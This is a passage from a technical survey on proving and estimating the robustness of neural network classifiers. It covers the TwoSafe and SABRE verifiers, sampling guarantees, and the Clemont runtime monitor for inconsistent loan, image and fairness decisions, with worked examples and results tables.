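Here e, a and b can each take any value from −1 to 1. The shared term e moves both inputs together across the range, while a and b move them separately by up to 0.025. The difference x − y is 0.025(a − b), so x and y never differ by more than 0.05. Athavale and colleagues prove that such formulas describe every close pair in the range and no others.

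Simpler formulas fail. If the copies shared all their terms, x would always equal y, so the verifier would miss every pair of different inputs. If they shared no terms, x and y could be 1 apart.

A set written as a centre plus terms of this kind is called a zonotope. TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for their difference. Linear steps are exact, but an unstable ReLU adds an error term to each copy. Tracking the difference separately keeps these errors from adding up. Athavale and colleagues show this by giving both copies of the two-neuron network the same input, so their outputs are identical. Subtracting the two separate approximations still allows the outputs to differ by 1, while the separately tracked difference is 0.

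At the output, TwoSafe checks whether the copies could output each pair of different labels with the required confidence. If no pair is possible, the property holds. If a pair might be possible, TwoSafe runs the network on a candidate pair of inputs to see whether the violation is real. If it is not, TwoSafe splits the problem and tries again.

Splitting the input range is riskier for global robustness than for local robustness. Suppose a verifier cut the loan applicants' range at 0.50 and checked each half separately. It would never compare 0.49 with 0.51, so it would miss the violating pairs and accept a false property as proven. TwoSafe instead halves the range of the shared term e. In one half, both applicants lie between 0 and 0.525, and in the other, both lie between 0.475 and 1. These two ranges overlap just enough to include every close pair.

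The experiments used four networks and a limit of two hours per problem. The earlier verifier, from 2024, had been tested on networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons. The table gives the lowest tested confidence threshold κ at which TwoSafe proved global robustness with ε = 0.001. The tested thresholds ranged from 0.6 to 0.99.

| What the network predicts | Inputs | ReLU neurons | One-sided property | Two-sided property | Earlier verifier |
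| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether law students pass the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.6, in 1.3 seconds | 0.6, in 2.0 seconds | Proved both |
| Types of particle at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9, in 0.7 seconds | 0.8, in 58 seconds | False counterexamples or timeouts |
| Manoeuvres to avoid aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.7, in 6,742 seconds | 0.6, in 6,914 seconds | False counterexamples or timeouts |
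| A person's activity, from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6, in 1.4 seconds | 0.6, in 11 seconds | Ran out of memory |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty here too. The largest network took seconds and needed no splitting, while the aircraft network took almost two hours and needed 168,798 splits for the two-sided property at 0.6. One likely reason is that the activity network's developers used L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero and often makes verification easier.

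The aircraft proofs are also the least informative, because they restrict three of the five inputs to narrow ranges, one to between 0.45 and 0.50, and may cover no sufficiently confident inputs.

The tolerance in these results is very small. The activity network's inputs run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is 1/2000 of a sensor's range. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the one-sided property only at κ = 0.99.

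### SABRE: splitting on the differences

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda and colleagues describe SABRE, which proves limits on how much one score can change between close inputs. SABRE starts with RaVeN, an earlier program that compares two copies of the network, one for each input, and bounds the difference between them at each neuron. If this bound is too loose, SABRE splits the problem into cases according to which copy has the larger value at some neuron.

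The two-neuron network needs only one such split. The difference entering the second ReLU, d₁ − d₂, lies between −0.1 and 0.1. RaVeN's straight-line limit says that the difference leaving this ReLU is at most 0.5(d₁ − d₂) + 0.05. The outputs can then differ by at most 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.05, or 0.15, which is above the required 0.12. SABRE considers two cases:

- If d₁ − d₂ is 0 or more, the ReLU passes on something between 0 and d₁ − d₂. The outputs then differ by something between d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁.
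- If d₁ − d₂ is 0 or less, the ReLU passes on something between d₁ − d₂ and 0. The outputs then differ by something between 2d₁ and d₁ + d₂.

Both d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁ always lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the property holds. Ordinary branch and bound would instead split on whether the ReLU is active in one copy, which leaves the other copy undecided. However, SABRE's method never determines whether individual ReLUs are active, so it is incomplete, and more time will not always produce an answer.

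The evaluation had 817 problems. RaVeN solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved 204 of the rest, for a total of 319 (39%). Fukuda and colleagues also tried two methods that split on individual ReLUs, and the last column shows the better one for each set of problems.

| Problems | Number | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on individual ReLUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
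| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 7 minutes | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 10 minutes | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 10 minutes | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 30 to 120 minutes | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 30 to 120 minutes | 9 | 33 | 24 |

On average, SABRE used about 20% of the time limit (roughly a minute and a half) on the aircraft problems and 66% on the convolutional digit network. RaVeN used less than 1% and about 10%, respectively.

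SABRE's weakness on CIFAR-10 comes from the smallest tolerance, ε = 1/256, where it solved 5 problems and the other methods solved 16 each. At ε = 3/256, it solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the weakness at the smallest tolerance to the network's many unstable ReLUs. When the copies are very close together, splitting on one small difference improves the final bound only slightly.

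In the image problems, "global" robustness covers only the close pairs in a region that extends between 2/256 and 12/256 from a single image. Such a proof covers all of those pairs, including many that ordinary local robustness does not compare, but it provides no guarantee for a different photograph. It resembles the resilience measure of Calzavara and colleagues more than a property of the whole input space.

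### How large a network can be

Reported limits on global verification depend on the property being verified. Athavale and colleagues state that earlier verifiers handled only tens of neurons, but they are referring to confidence-based properties. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already put the limit at several thousand neurons for the best method of the time, which computed somewhat loose bounds on changes in the outputs.

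*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) approximates the ReLUs, which makes the bound looser, and links each neuron to its counterpart in a second copy of the network. The paper explains that a global proof is useful because nobody knows in advance which inputs a system will receive, and in most practical systems a local verifier is too slow to check each one as it arrives.

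Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, some with over a billion parameters, largely avoid the problem because verifying them doesn't require a second copy of the network. None of the three tools can come close to verifying an ordinary network of that size, so anyone who will need a global proof for a large classifier should plan for it before training.

### Estimating the failing share

Sampling needs no second copy either. It draws inputs independently from the distribution the classifier will be used on, checks local robustness at each, and counts the failures.

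If a share p of inputs fail, the probability that n sampled inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if all 300 inputs pass, the failing share is below about 1% with 95% statistical confidence. When all n inputs pass, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that fewer than one input in a million fails would take about three million passes. If three of the 300 inputs fail, the limit rises from 1% to about 2.6%.

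The inputs have to be independent, so 300 consecutive frames of one video would not qualify. Each check also needs a definite answer. If a verifier returns "unknown", it is safest to count that input as a failure. If the check is only an attack, the result bounds only how often that attack would succeed.

Suppose only 0.5% of this year's loan applicants fall in the strip from 0.45 to 0.55, where local robustness fails. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them, and the bank would then correctly report a failing share below 1%. The classifier still gives different answers at 0.49 and 0.51. If 10% of next year's applicants fall in the strip, the same classifier will have a failing share of 10%.

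Sampling can also estimate robustness separately for confident inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) records the softmax confidence of each sampled input and its distance to the nearest counterexample. The predicted robustness for any confidence threshold κ is the shortest distance among sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. In the loan example, every applicant with a confidence of 0.88 or more is at least 0.05 from the decision threshold, so the prediction for κ = 0.88 would be about 0.05.

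A sample of 989,534 images is enough to state with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs with confidence above a given κ are less robust than predicted. This holds for all values of κ at once, as long as at least 1% of all inputs are that confident. If κ and the distance were fixed in advance, 459 confident inputs without a failure would be enough, or about 46,000 inputs in total if one in a hundred is confident. The larger sample is needed so that κ can be chosen afterwards.

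The required number does not depend on the network's size or the number of pixels, because only the two recorded numbers matter. Blohm and colleagues applied the method to a network with 9.5 million parameters, and each run took between 39 minutes and about five hours. In 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks, separate test images were consistent with the guarantee for every κ.

For the largest networks, they measured distances with a PGD attack because a verifier would have been too slow. Those guarantees are therefore about the distance to the counterexamples PGD found, and closer ones may exist. Their results with a sound verifier only cover networks with up to about 1.7 million parameters, and those results allow a failing share of up to 5% instead of 1%.

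### What exactly the estimate counts

Sampling methods differ in what they count as a failure. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks: A Probabilistic and Practical Approach* that real inputs do not come from an adversary, so robustness only needs to hold with high probability over the input distribution. They use a verifier to find regions that may contain violations and then sample more heavily there. *gRoMA* (2023), by Levy and colleagues, estimates the probability that two close inputs in a region have scores that differ too much. According to Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, gRoMA's evaluation used 100 samples.

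Other methods start from particular attacks. *PROSAC* (2025) gives statistical guarantees for a model under a chosen attack, and finds vision transformers generally more robust than ResNets, an older type of image network. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) tests individual inputs paired with their correct labels and combines the results into global bounds, so a stable but wrong answer still counts against the classifier.

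*Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* bounds the probability of a failure when both the input and the change to it are random. Such a bound is much weaker than a guarantee that every possible change is harmless. For example, the rejected applicant at 0.46 has approved neighbours within 0.05, but a random change of up to 0.05 in either direction leads to approval only 10% of the time.

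*Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) relaxes Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition for fairness. Two people drawn at random must have chances of approval that differ by at most the distance between them plus a small allowance, except with a small probability α. The loan classifier is far from meeting this condition, because about half of all random pairs have one applicant on each side of the threshold.

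The same idea works with the pair condition, and its results look very different from those of local checks. If applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the loan classifier has at least four failure rates:

| What counts as a failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| An applicant has some possible neighbour with a different label | 10% |
| A random change of up to 0.05 alters an applicant's label | 2.5% |
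| Two random applicants who are close get different labels | 2.6% |
| Two random applicants are close and get different labels | 0.25% |

The last figure is forty times smaller than the first, for the same classifier and tolerance. It is low mainly because more than 90% of random pairs are not close. With photographs and a pixel norm, almost no random pairs would be close, so even a very fragile classifier could score near zero. An estimate based on pairs should therefore come with the number of close pairs in the sample. Such an estimate can also hide how unevenly the failures are distributed. In the loan example, all the violating pairs involve the same tenth of applicants.

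### Meaningless inputs and changing data

A proof over the whole input space also covers meaningless inputs. This is an advantage if an attacker can submit arbitrary inputs, but otherwise it can make the result needlessly pessimistic. For rotated digits, VHAGaR found that label changes were possible at up to 80% of the maximum margin, while the search among dataset images found none above 11%. Both results can be right, because the dataset does not contain the images that VHAGaR found. For a system that only receives scanned digits, 11% may be closer to the relevant figure, but it is not a guarantee, since a scanned digit outside the dataset could change label at a higher margin.

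Random pixel values almost never look like digits, so a low failure rate on them is not evidence that a classifier is robust on digits. A generative model can supply more realistic samples, as in Fijalkow and Gupta's definition, but the estimate then applies to generated images rather than real ones.

A proof still holds when the data changes, as long as the new inputs stay inside the region it covers. An estimate has to be corrected for the change. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the old and new distributions, a failing share below 1% could rise to at most 1% + Λ. For example, the limit is 3% when Λ is two percentage points.

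Estimates for confident inputs are much more sensitive to Λ, because confident inputs may be rare. Blohm and colleagues prove that their limit becomes (η + Λ)/(q − Λ), where η is the allowed share of failures among all inputs and q is the minimum share of confident ones. In their large experiment, η is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, so the original limit is 1%. A Λ of only 0.001 raises it to about 12%, and at 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

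Their experiments contain a likely example. They sampled by adding noise to validation images, which only approximates the distribution of the test images. Nineteen runs contradicted the guarantee, five of them on a single split of the digit data. The researchers suggest that this kind of mismatch may be the cause.

An attacker can change the distribution on purpose. If 1% of inputs fail, random users will encounter failures about 1% of the time, but someone who can query the classifier can search for a failing input and submit it repeatedly. The correction for Λ doesn't help, because the attacker's inputs may be nothing like the sample. To guard against this, a bank needs either a proof that covers every input an attacker can submit or a check on each input as it arrives.

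## Monitoring the decisions of a deployed classifier

Running a local verifier on each application as a bank receives it requires the classifier's weights and is usually too slow. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues introduced a monitor that needs only the inputs and outputs. It compares each new decision with all the earlier ones and reports those that form a violating pair with it. Their tool, Clemont, offers several versions of the monitor that search the earlier decisions in different ways.

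### What the monitor reports

A decision is an input together with the output that the classifier gave it. The monitor stores every decision. When the classifier gives a new input xₙ₊₁ the output zₙ₊₁, the monitor returns every past decision (xᵢ, zᵢ) for which

d_X(xₙ₊₁, xᵢ) ≤ ε and d_Z(zₙ₊₁, zᵢ) > δ

These past decisions form the witness set of the new decision. The monitor checks each pair in the run once, when the later input arrives, so the run is runtime robust exactly when every witness set is empty.

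The table shows the monitor at each step of the loan run from the first section, with a sixth application added at 0.49. As before, ε is 0.05 and any change of label counts as too large.

| New decision | Past inputs within 0.05 | Witness set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20, reject | None | Empty |
| 0.48, reject | None | Empty |
| 0.70, approve | None | Empty |
| 0.90, approve | None | Empty |
| 0.52, approve | 0.48 (rejected) | 0.48 |
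| 0.49, reject | 0.48 (rejected), 0.52 (approved) | 0.52 |

For the application at 0.52, the monitor returns 0.48 as a witness. For the application at 0.49, it finds two close inputs, 0.48 and 0.52, but returns only 0.52, because the bank rejected both 0.48 and 0.49.

Gupta and colleagues suggest sending the witness set to human experts. A reviewer at the bank would compare the two applications and could change either decision, or conclude that the applicants were not really similar. The monitor cannot search until it has the new output, so a bank that wants to catch inconsistent decisions before applicants hear of them has to hold each decision until the search ends.

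Changing a decision after an alarm may help the applicant, but the violation is permanent because the run records the classifier's original decision. The monitor remains useful after the first alarm because it can find more violating pairs, each of which may reveal a different problem.

The definition of runtime robustness assumes that one classifier made all the decisions in a run. If the bank retrains its classifier but keeps the old decisions in the monitor's memory, some alarms will show only that the two versions decide differently, not that either is inconsistent. The bank may still want to know about these cases, since a rejected applicant could complain about them. To judge the new version alone, the bank has to start a new run.

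### Searching by input, then filtering by output

Fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search finds all stored points within a set distance of a new point. Gupta and colleagues turn the monitoring problem into such a search by defining a single distance between decisions. This distance equals the distance between the inputs if the outputs differ by at least δ, and is infinite otherwise. Every past decision within ε of the new one is then a witness.

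This distance is not a metric, although they call it one. In a metric, every point is at distance 0 from itself, but here decisions with the same output are infinitely far apart, so every decision is infinitely far from itself. The distance also violates the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The rejections at 0.48 and 0.49 are infinitely far apart, yet both are within 0.04 of the approval at 0.52. Many search methods use the triangle inequality to skip points, so they could miss witnesses if run directly on the combined distance.

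The combined distance also counts outputs exactly δ apart as a violation, but the monitor's definition does not. This difference can matter for scores but not for labels.

A clearer method is to search for close inputs using d_X alone and then drop those with similar outputs. This gives exactly the witness set, and d_X can be an ordinary norm that standard search methods support. However, the search may collect many close inputs with the same label, which must then be discarded. With two labels, the bank could avoid this by keeping approved and rejected applicants in separate lists and searching only the list with the opposite decision.

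### Five ways to find close inputs

The simplest method, brute force, measures the distance from the new input to every stored one. If each input consists of d numbers, the work at step n is proportional to d · n. A run of 20,000 decisions requires about 200 million comparisons. Clemont runs this search with Faiss, a fast search library from Meta.

Other methods build an index, a data structure that lets the search skip most stored inputs. In the table, m is the number of stored inputs within ε of the new one, and all complexities omit constant factors.

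| Method | Distance | Cost of building the index | Cost of one search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | Any | None | d · n |
| k-d tree | L2 or L∞ | d · n log n | d · n^(1 − 1/d) + d · m |
| Sorting-based search (SNN) | L2, but not L∞ | n log n + n · d² | d² + log n, plus d for each remaining candidate |
| Binary decision diagram | L∞ only | Small update after each input | Exponential in the number of bits at worst, usually much less |

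A k-d tree repeatedly divides the stored inputs in two. In the loan example, the first cut might be at 0.50. For a new applicant at 0.70, every stored applicant within 0.05 is above the cut, so the search can skip the lower half. For an applicant at 0.52, the search has to cover both sides, because the range from 0.47 to 0.57 crosses the cut.

With more features, a neighbourhood crosses more cuts and the tree helps less. For a million stored inputs, the factor n^(1 − 1/d) is 1,000 when d is 2, about 560,000 when d is 24, and about 965,000 when d is 384. At 384 features, the search has to examine nearly every stored input, so the tree is not worth building.

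Sorting-based search gives each input a single number, its key, and stores the inputs in key order. The keys are chosen so that inputs whose keys differ by more than ε are also more than ε apart. The first feature of each input would work as a basic key. For a new input, the method uses binary search to find the stored keys within ε of the new key, then measures the actual distance only for those inputs.

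Gupta and colleagues' own method uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which engineers use in hardware verification to store large yes-or-no functions compactly. The monitor cuts the range of each numerical feature into intervals of width ε, which divides the input space into boxes. One BDD records which boxes already contain an input, and another describes which boxes touch. When a new input arrives, there are three possibilities:

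- Neither its box nor any touching box contains an earlier input. There are no close inputs and the search ends.
- Only its own box contains earlier inputs. All of them are within ε in the L∞ distance, so the monitor does not have to measure anything.
- Some touching box contains earlier inputs. These may or may not be close, so the monitor measures the distance to each input in the occupied boxes nearby.

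In the loan run, the application at 0.70 is in the box from 0.70 to 0.75. There are no earlier applications in that box or the neighbouring ones, so the search ends immediately. The application at 0.52 is in the box from 0.50 to 0.55, and the neighbouring box contains the earlier application at 0.48. The monitor measures a distance of 0.04 between the two and finds the violation. If the earlier application had been at 0.46, it would still be in the neighbouring box, but the distance of 0.06 would be too large to count as a violation.

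The BDDs matter when there are many features because they handle whole groups of boxes together. In 24 dimensions, a box and the boxes touching it number 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, which is too many for a program to look up one at a time.

Under L∞, a monitor can also divide the features among several processors, because two inputs are within ε exactly when they are within ε in every feature. Suppose the bank uses two numbers per applicant and a new application arrives at (0.49, 0.30). The stored applicants are A at (0.50, 0.90), B at (0.80, 0.32) and C at (0.47, 0.33). One processor searches the first feature for values within ε and finds A and C. The other searches the second feature and finds B and C. C is the only stored applicant within ε of the new one, because only C appears in both lists.

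Each processor searches fewer dimensions, which helps methods such as k-d trees and BDDs that slow down as the number of dimensions increases. This does not work directly for L2, because two applicants who differ by 0.04 in each of two features would pass both searches, but their L2 distance is about 0.057.

### How often to rebuild an index

Most index structures are designed for a fixed set of points, but a monitor adds one after every decision. Rebuilding a k-d tree each time would take far more computation than it saves. Gupta and colleagues therefore keep an indexed long-term memory and an unindexed short-term memory for the latest decisions. For each new input, the monitor searches the long-term memory with the index and the short-term memory by brute force. Once the short-term memory holds τ decisions, the monitor moves them to the long-term memory and rebuilds the index.

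If f is the cost of a rebuild, g the cost of a search with the index and h(i) the cost of a brute-force search among i recent decisions, the average cost per decision is

T(τ) = (f(n + τ) + τ · g(n) + h(1) + … + h(τ)) / τ

A smaller τ shortens the brute-force searches but makes rebuilding more frequent. Suppose a rebuild takes 2 seconds and each brute-force comparison takes 0.001 milliseconds. The table leaves out the time for the indexed search, which does not depend on τ.

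| τ | Rebuilding, per decision | Brute force, per decision | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms | 10.1 ms |
| 2,000 | 1 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| 20,000 | 0.1 ms | 10 ms | 10.1 ms |

The best τ, here 2,000, is the one at which rebuilds and comparisons take the same total time. If one rebuild takes time F and one comparison takes time c, the best τ is about √(2F/c). Rebuilds take longer as the history grows, so τ should grow too, roughly doubling when the history becomes four times as long.

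The average doesn't show an occasional two-second delay. With τ at 2,000, one applicant in 2,000 waits for the index rebuild unless it runs in the background. In future work, Gupta and colleagues plan to buffer new inputs during long computations and add indexes that accept new points without a full rebuild.

Clemont uses only exact search methods. Approximate methods would be faster still, but they can report pairs that are not violations and miss pairs that are. A monitor can remove the false reports by measuring the actual distance, but it cannot detect a missed pair without searching again.

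### Violations in image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues ran their monitors on adversarial robustness, semantic robustness and individual fairness tasks. For the image tasks, they took the best and worst models from the public leaderboard RobustBench and fed them a sequence of images, some deliberately altered. The table reproduces their published adversarial results, all of which use the L∞ distance.

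| Images | Length of run | ε | Base model: parameters | Base model: violations | Robust model: parameters | Robust model: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 8/255 | 36 million | 0.948 | 366 million | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 8/255 | 11 million | 0.344 | 267 million | 0.316 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 4/255 | 26 million | 0.767 | 198 million | 0.186 |

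These numbers look like fractions, although the published column is headed "Violations (%)". If 0.948 were a percentage, the monitor would have raised an alarm on only about 190 of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The base model has 0% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, so nearly every attack on it should have produced a violation.

RobustBench makes it possible to test this. Its standard attack targets only the images that a model classifies correctly. In a sample run in the RobustBench documentation, a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly, an accuracy of 92%. The attack succeeded on 19 of the 46, which lowered the accuracy to 54%. The predicted label therefore changed for 38% of all images, which is the accuracy before the attack minus the accuracy after it. If Gupta and colleagues ran a similar attack and gave the monitor both versions of each image, their violation rates should be close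 to this difference.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Difference, as a fraction | Published violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, base | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, base | 53.83% | 18.95% | 0.349 | 0.344 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 75.22% | 42.67% | 0.326 | 0.316 |

All four published rates are within about one percentage point of the difference. Where the two are not equal, the published rate is slightly lower, as expected if Gupta and colleagues used a slightly weaker attack. The adversarial rates are therefore almost certainly fractions, so 0.948 means about 95%, although Gupta and colleagues do not state this.

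The rates also seem to be shares of the attacked images, not of all inputs in the run. The 20,000 inputs are presumably 10,000 test images and their 10,000 altered copies. The monitor raises an alarm only for the second image of each pair, so it could raise alarms for at most half of the inputs, even if every attack succeeded.

Robust training cut violations from 95% to 20% on CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 19% on ImageNet, but only from 34% to 32% on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-100 was small partly because the "base" model, the last of the 38 entries on the RobustBench list, had also been trained against attacks. That model also misclassifies nearly half of the unchanged images, and the attack leaves those alone, so they add no violations. The robust model is right more than twice as often under attack, but its higher accuracy also gives the attack more correct labels to change. Because the violation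 rate measures consistency, a poor classifier can score almost as well as a good one.

These runs favoured the monitor in one respect, because each attacked image had its original in the same run. A real attacker has no reason to submit the original. Without it, the monitor would raise an alarm only if somebody else had submitted a nearly identical image.

For semantic robustness, Gupta and colleagues monitored images with added frost, fog and other corruptions, and measured distances between embeddings. They show the violation rates only in a chart. Violations mostly became rarer as the corruption grew stronger, except with changes in contrast. Such a drop may only mean that fewer images are within ε of each other, so someone who monitors a camera should check how many close pairs the monitor found before treating fewer alarms as a sign of robustness.

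### Violations in decisions about people

The fairness experiments used three standard datasets: German credit applications, the Adult census data on income, and COMPAS. Gupta and colleagues used the L∞ distance with ε = 0.16 and took pairs of networks from Ruoss and colleagues (2020) and from CertiFair, the method of Khedr and Shoukry (2023). Each pair has an ordinary network and one trained to be fair. The rates are percentages, since values such as 55.4 cannot be fractions.

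| Data | Decisions | Features | Ruoss and colleagues: ordinary | Ruoss and colleagues: fair | CertiFair: ordinary | CertiFair: fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 1,000 | 31 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 48,800 | 15 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 18 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

CertiFair removed almost 90% of the violations on Adult but only about a quarter on COMPAS. Even the fair COMPAS network would have produced about 2,500 alarms over the run, more than most review teams could read closely. The two ordinary COMPAS networks also differ, at 1.8% and 55.4%, although the data and the tolerance are the same. A monitor can therefore help in choosing between networks even if neither was trained for fairness.

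A violation rate also depends on how long the run is, because later applicants have more past decisions to conflict with. Suppose loan applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The probability that the next one has a witness is then as follows:

| Decisions already stored | Probability of a violation at the next decision |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% |

The probability approaches 10%, the share of applicants for whom the classifier is not locally robust, even though the classifier does not change. Someone who compares two models by their violation rates should therefore run both on the same inputs, as Gupta and colleagues did for each pair. A rising rate in a deployed system may just mean that the monitor's memory is filling up.

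### Is brute force always fastest?

Gupta and colleagues write that brute force outperformed every other method in every category of these experiments. The table gives the average time per decision in milliseconds and the brute-force monitor's memory use.

| Task and data | Brute force | k-d tree | Third method | Memory, brute force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 3.71 | 6.09 | 1.87 (k-d tree, 16 threads) | 2.2 GB |
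| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 5.47 | 32.04 | 9.73 (k-d tree, 16 threads) | 2.1 GB |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | 260 | 7,730 | 620 (k-d tree, 16 threads) | 64 GB |
| Semantic, CIFAR-10 | 2.36 | 83.75 | 12.75 (SNN) | 0.4 GB |
| Semantic, CIFAR-100 | 4.53 | 59.26 | 37.80 (SNN) | 0.4 GB |
| Semantic, ImageNet | 32.78 | 200 | 60.25 (SNN) | 0.4 GB |
| Fairness, German credit | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 (BDD) | 0.2 GB |
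| Fairness, Adult | 0.69 | 1.21 | 5.38 (BDD) | 0.3 GB |
| Fairness, COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.50 (BDD) | 0.2 GB |

The claim is nearly right, since brute force was fastest in seven of the nine rows. On the German data, the k-d tree was faster by a hundredth of a millisecond, which is too little to matter. The only meaningful exception is CIFAR-10, where a k-d tree on 16 threads took half as long as brute force. But on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images of the same size, the 16-thread tree took almost twice as long as brute force. Such timings evidently depend a good deal on the data or the test conditions, so a single row is weak evidence for any method.

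Most of the monitors ran on laptops with 8 GB of memory. Their speed does not depend on the size of the classifier, so they could monitor a network with 366 million parameters, whereas global verifiers struggle with networks of a few thousand neurons. The size of the inputs matters much more. An ImageNet image has about 150,500 numbers, and after 10,000 images the brute-force monitor could process only about four per second. That experiment needed a machine with 256 GB of memory. At four bytes each, the stored numbers should take up about 6 GB, so a more efficient program would probably need far less memory.

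These runs were short, and brute force slows down with every decision, so Gupta and colleagues tested longer runs on 10.5 million entries from HIGGS, a physics dataset, with made-up outputs. They tried 12 and 24 dimensions and tolerances of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The BDD monitor was fastest with few dimensions and a large ε, where it beat k-d trees under L∞. K-d trees did very well under L2, and brute force and SNN were reasonably fast throughout.

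A larger ε means fewer boxes, which makes the BDD monitor's diagrams smaller, but each box contains more inputs, so the monitor has to measure more distances. The monitor works best when the stored inputs are sparse.

In a further test on parts of ImageNet images, the BDD monitor became the slowest as the number of dimensions grew. Dividing the features among processors helped a great deal, until coordinating the extra threads took more time than they saved. The experiments suggest starting with brute force and considering an index only if the search can no longer keep up with new inputs.

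### Earlier forms of the runtime property

The idea of judging a decision against those already made is older than the name "runtime robustness". In 2018, Gupta and Kamble proposed two versions of individual fairness for decisions that arrive one after another. Let aₜ be the decision at time t, on a scale from 0 (worst for the applicant) to 1 (best), and let d be the distance between two applicants. In the simplest case, with a constant K, the two definitions are:

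- Fairness across time: |aₜ − aₛ| ≤ K · d for any two times s and t.
- Fairness in hindsight: aₜ ≥ aₛ − K · d for every earlier time s.

Fairness across time replaces the two tolerances in the runtime property with a Lipschitz condition. Fairness in hindsight lets decisions become more generous, and is the one-sided rule from the section on distances.

Suppose K is 10, a rejection counts as 0 and an approval as 1. The applicants at 0.48 and 0.52 are 0.04 apart, so the bank's decisions on them may differ by at most 0.4. If the bank first rejects the applicant at 0.48 and then approves the one at 0.52, it violates fairness across time but not fairness in hindsight, because the later applicant got the better decision. If the approval comes first, the bank violates both.

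Gupta and Kamble studied how much a bank loses by following these rules while it is still learning whom to lend to; they did not build a monitor. If age is all the bank knows about applicants, fairness across time requires it to lend every later 18-year-old the same amount as the first. The bank then repeats any early mistake forever, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Fairness in hindsight allows the bank to start everyone on a small loan and raise the amounts once it knows more. In a broad range of settings, their algorithm for doing this makes the loss grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

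A bank with a symmetric monitor has a similar problem. If it corrects a policy that was too strict, the monitor will raise alarms because the new approvals conflict with old rejections of similar applicants. The monitor could avoid this by reporting only witnesses whom the bank treated better than the new applicant, without changing the search for close inputs.

Gupta and Kamble also describe a 2018 proposal by Heidari and Krause that requires similar treatment only for people who arrive within a fixed number of time periods of each other. A monitor for this rule could delete older decisions, which would limit its memory use and search time, but it would miss any inconsistency between decisions made further apart.

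*Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) monitors individual fairness using requirements that programmers add to their code as annotations. Gupta and colleagues describe it as the only earlier work on monitoring individual fairness that they know of, and compare its method to their own brute-force monitor. They add that brute force does not suffice in many of their benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with how well it did in their table. Their clearer advance is that Clemont doesn't need access to the program's code.

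### Why group fairness needs less memory

Most fairness monitors compare groups rather than pairs of individuals. Demographic parity, for example, requires a bank to approve nearly the same share of applicants from each of two groups. A monitor for it needs only four counts, the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each group. It updates these after each decision and can then discard the application. If the bank has approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 900 from the other, the approval rates are 60% and 50%.

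The monitor for runtime robustness cannot discard past applicants, because any of them may be a witness for a future one. If it had discarded the applicant at 0.48, it would not have detected the violation at 0.52. The bank therefore has to keep every applicant's details until the run ends, which may be a privacy problem as well as a technical one.

The two kinds of monitor also differ in how permanent and how exact their findings are. A violating pair is an exact fact about two decisions, and it remains in the run. A gap of ten percentage points between two groups can close again as more applications arrive. A group monitor also usually estimates an underlying probability, so its result has a margin of error. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes such statistical monitors. One estimates the gap between two groups' average credit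 scores as a bank lends and borrowers repay or default, and gives an error bound with each estimate.

In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues compute approval and error rates from a stream of events, which can include events that come much later than the decision, such as a defendant reoffending. Their newer tool, presented in *FairMon* (2026), can express demographic parity in a single line and plots the results as they change.

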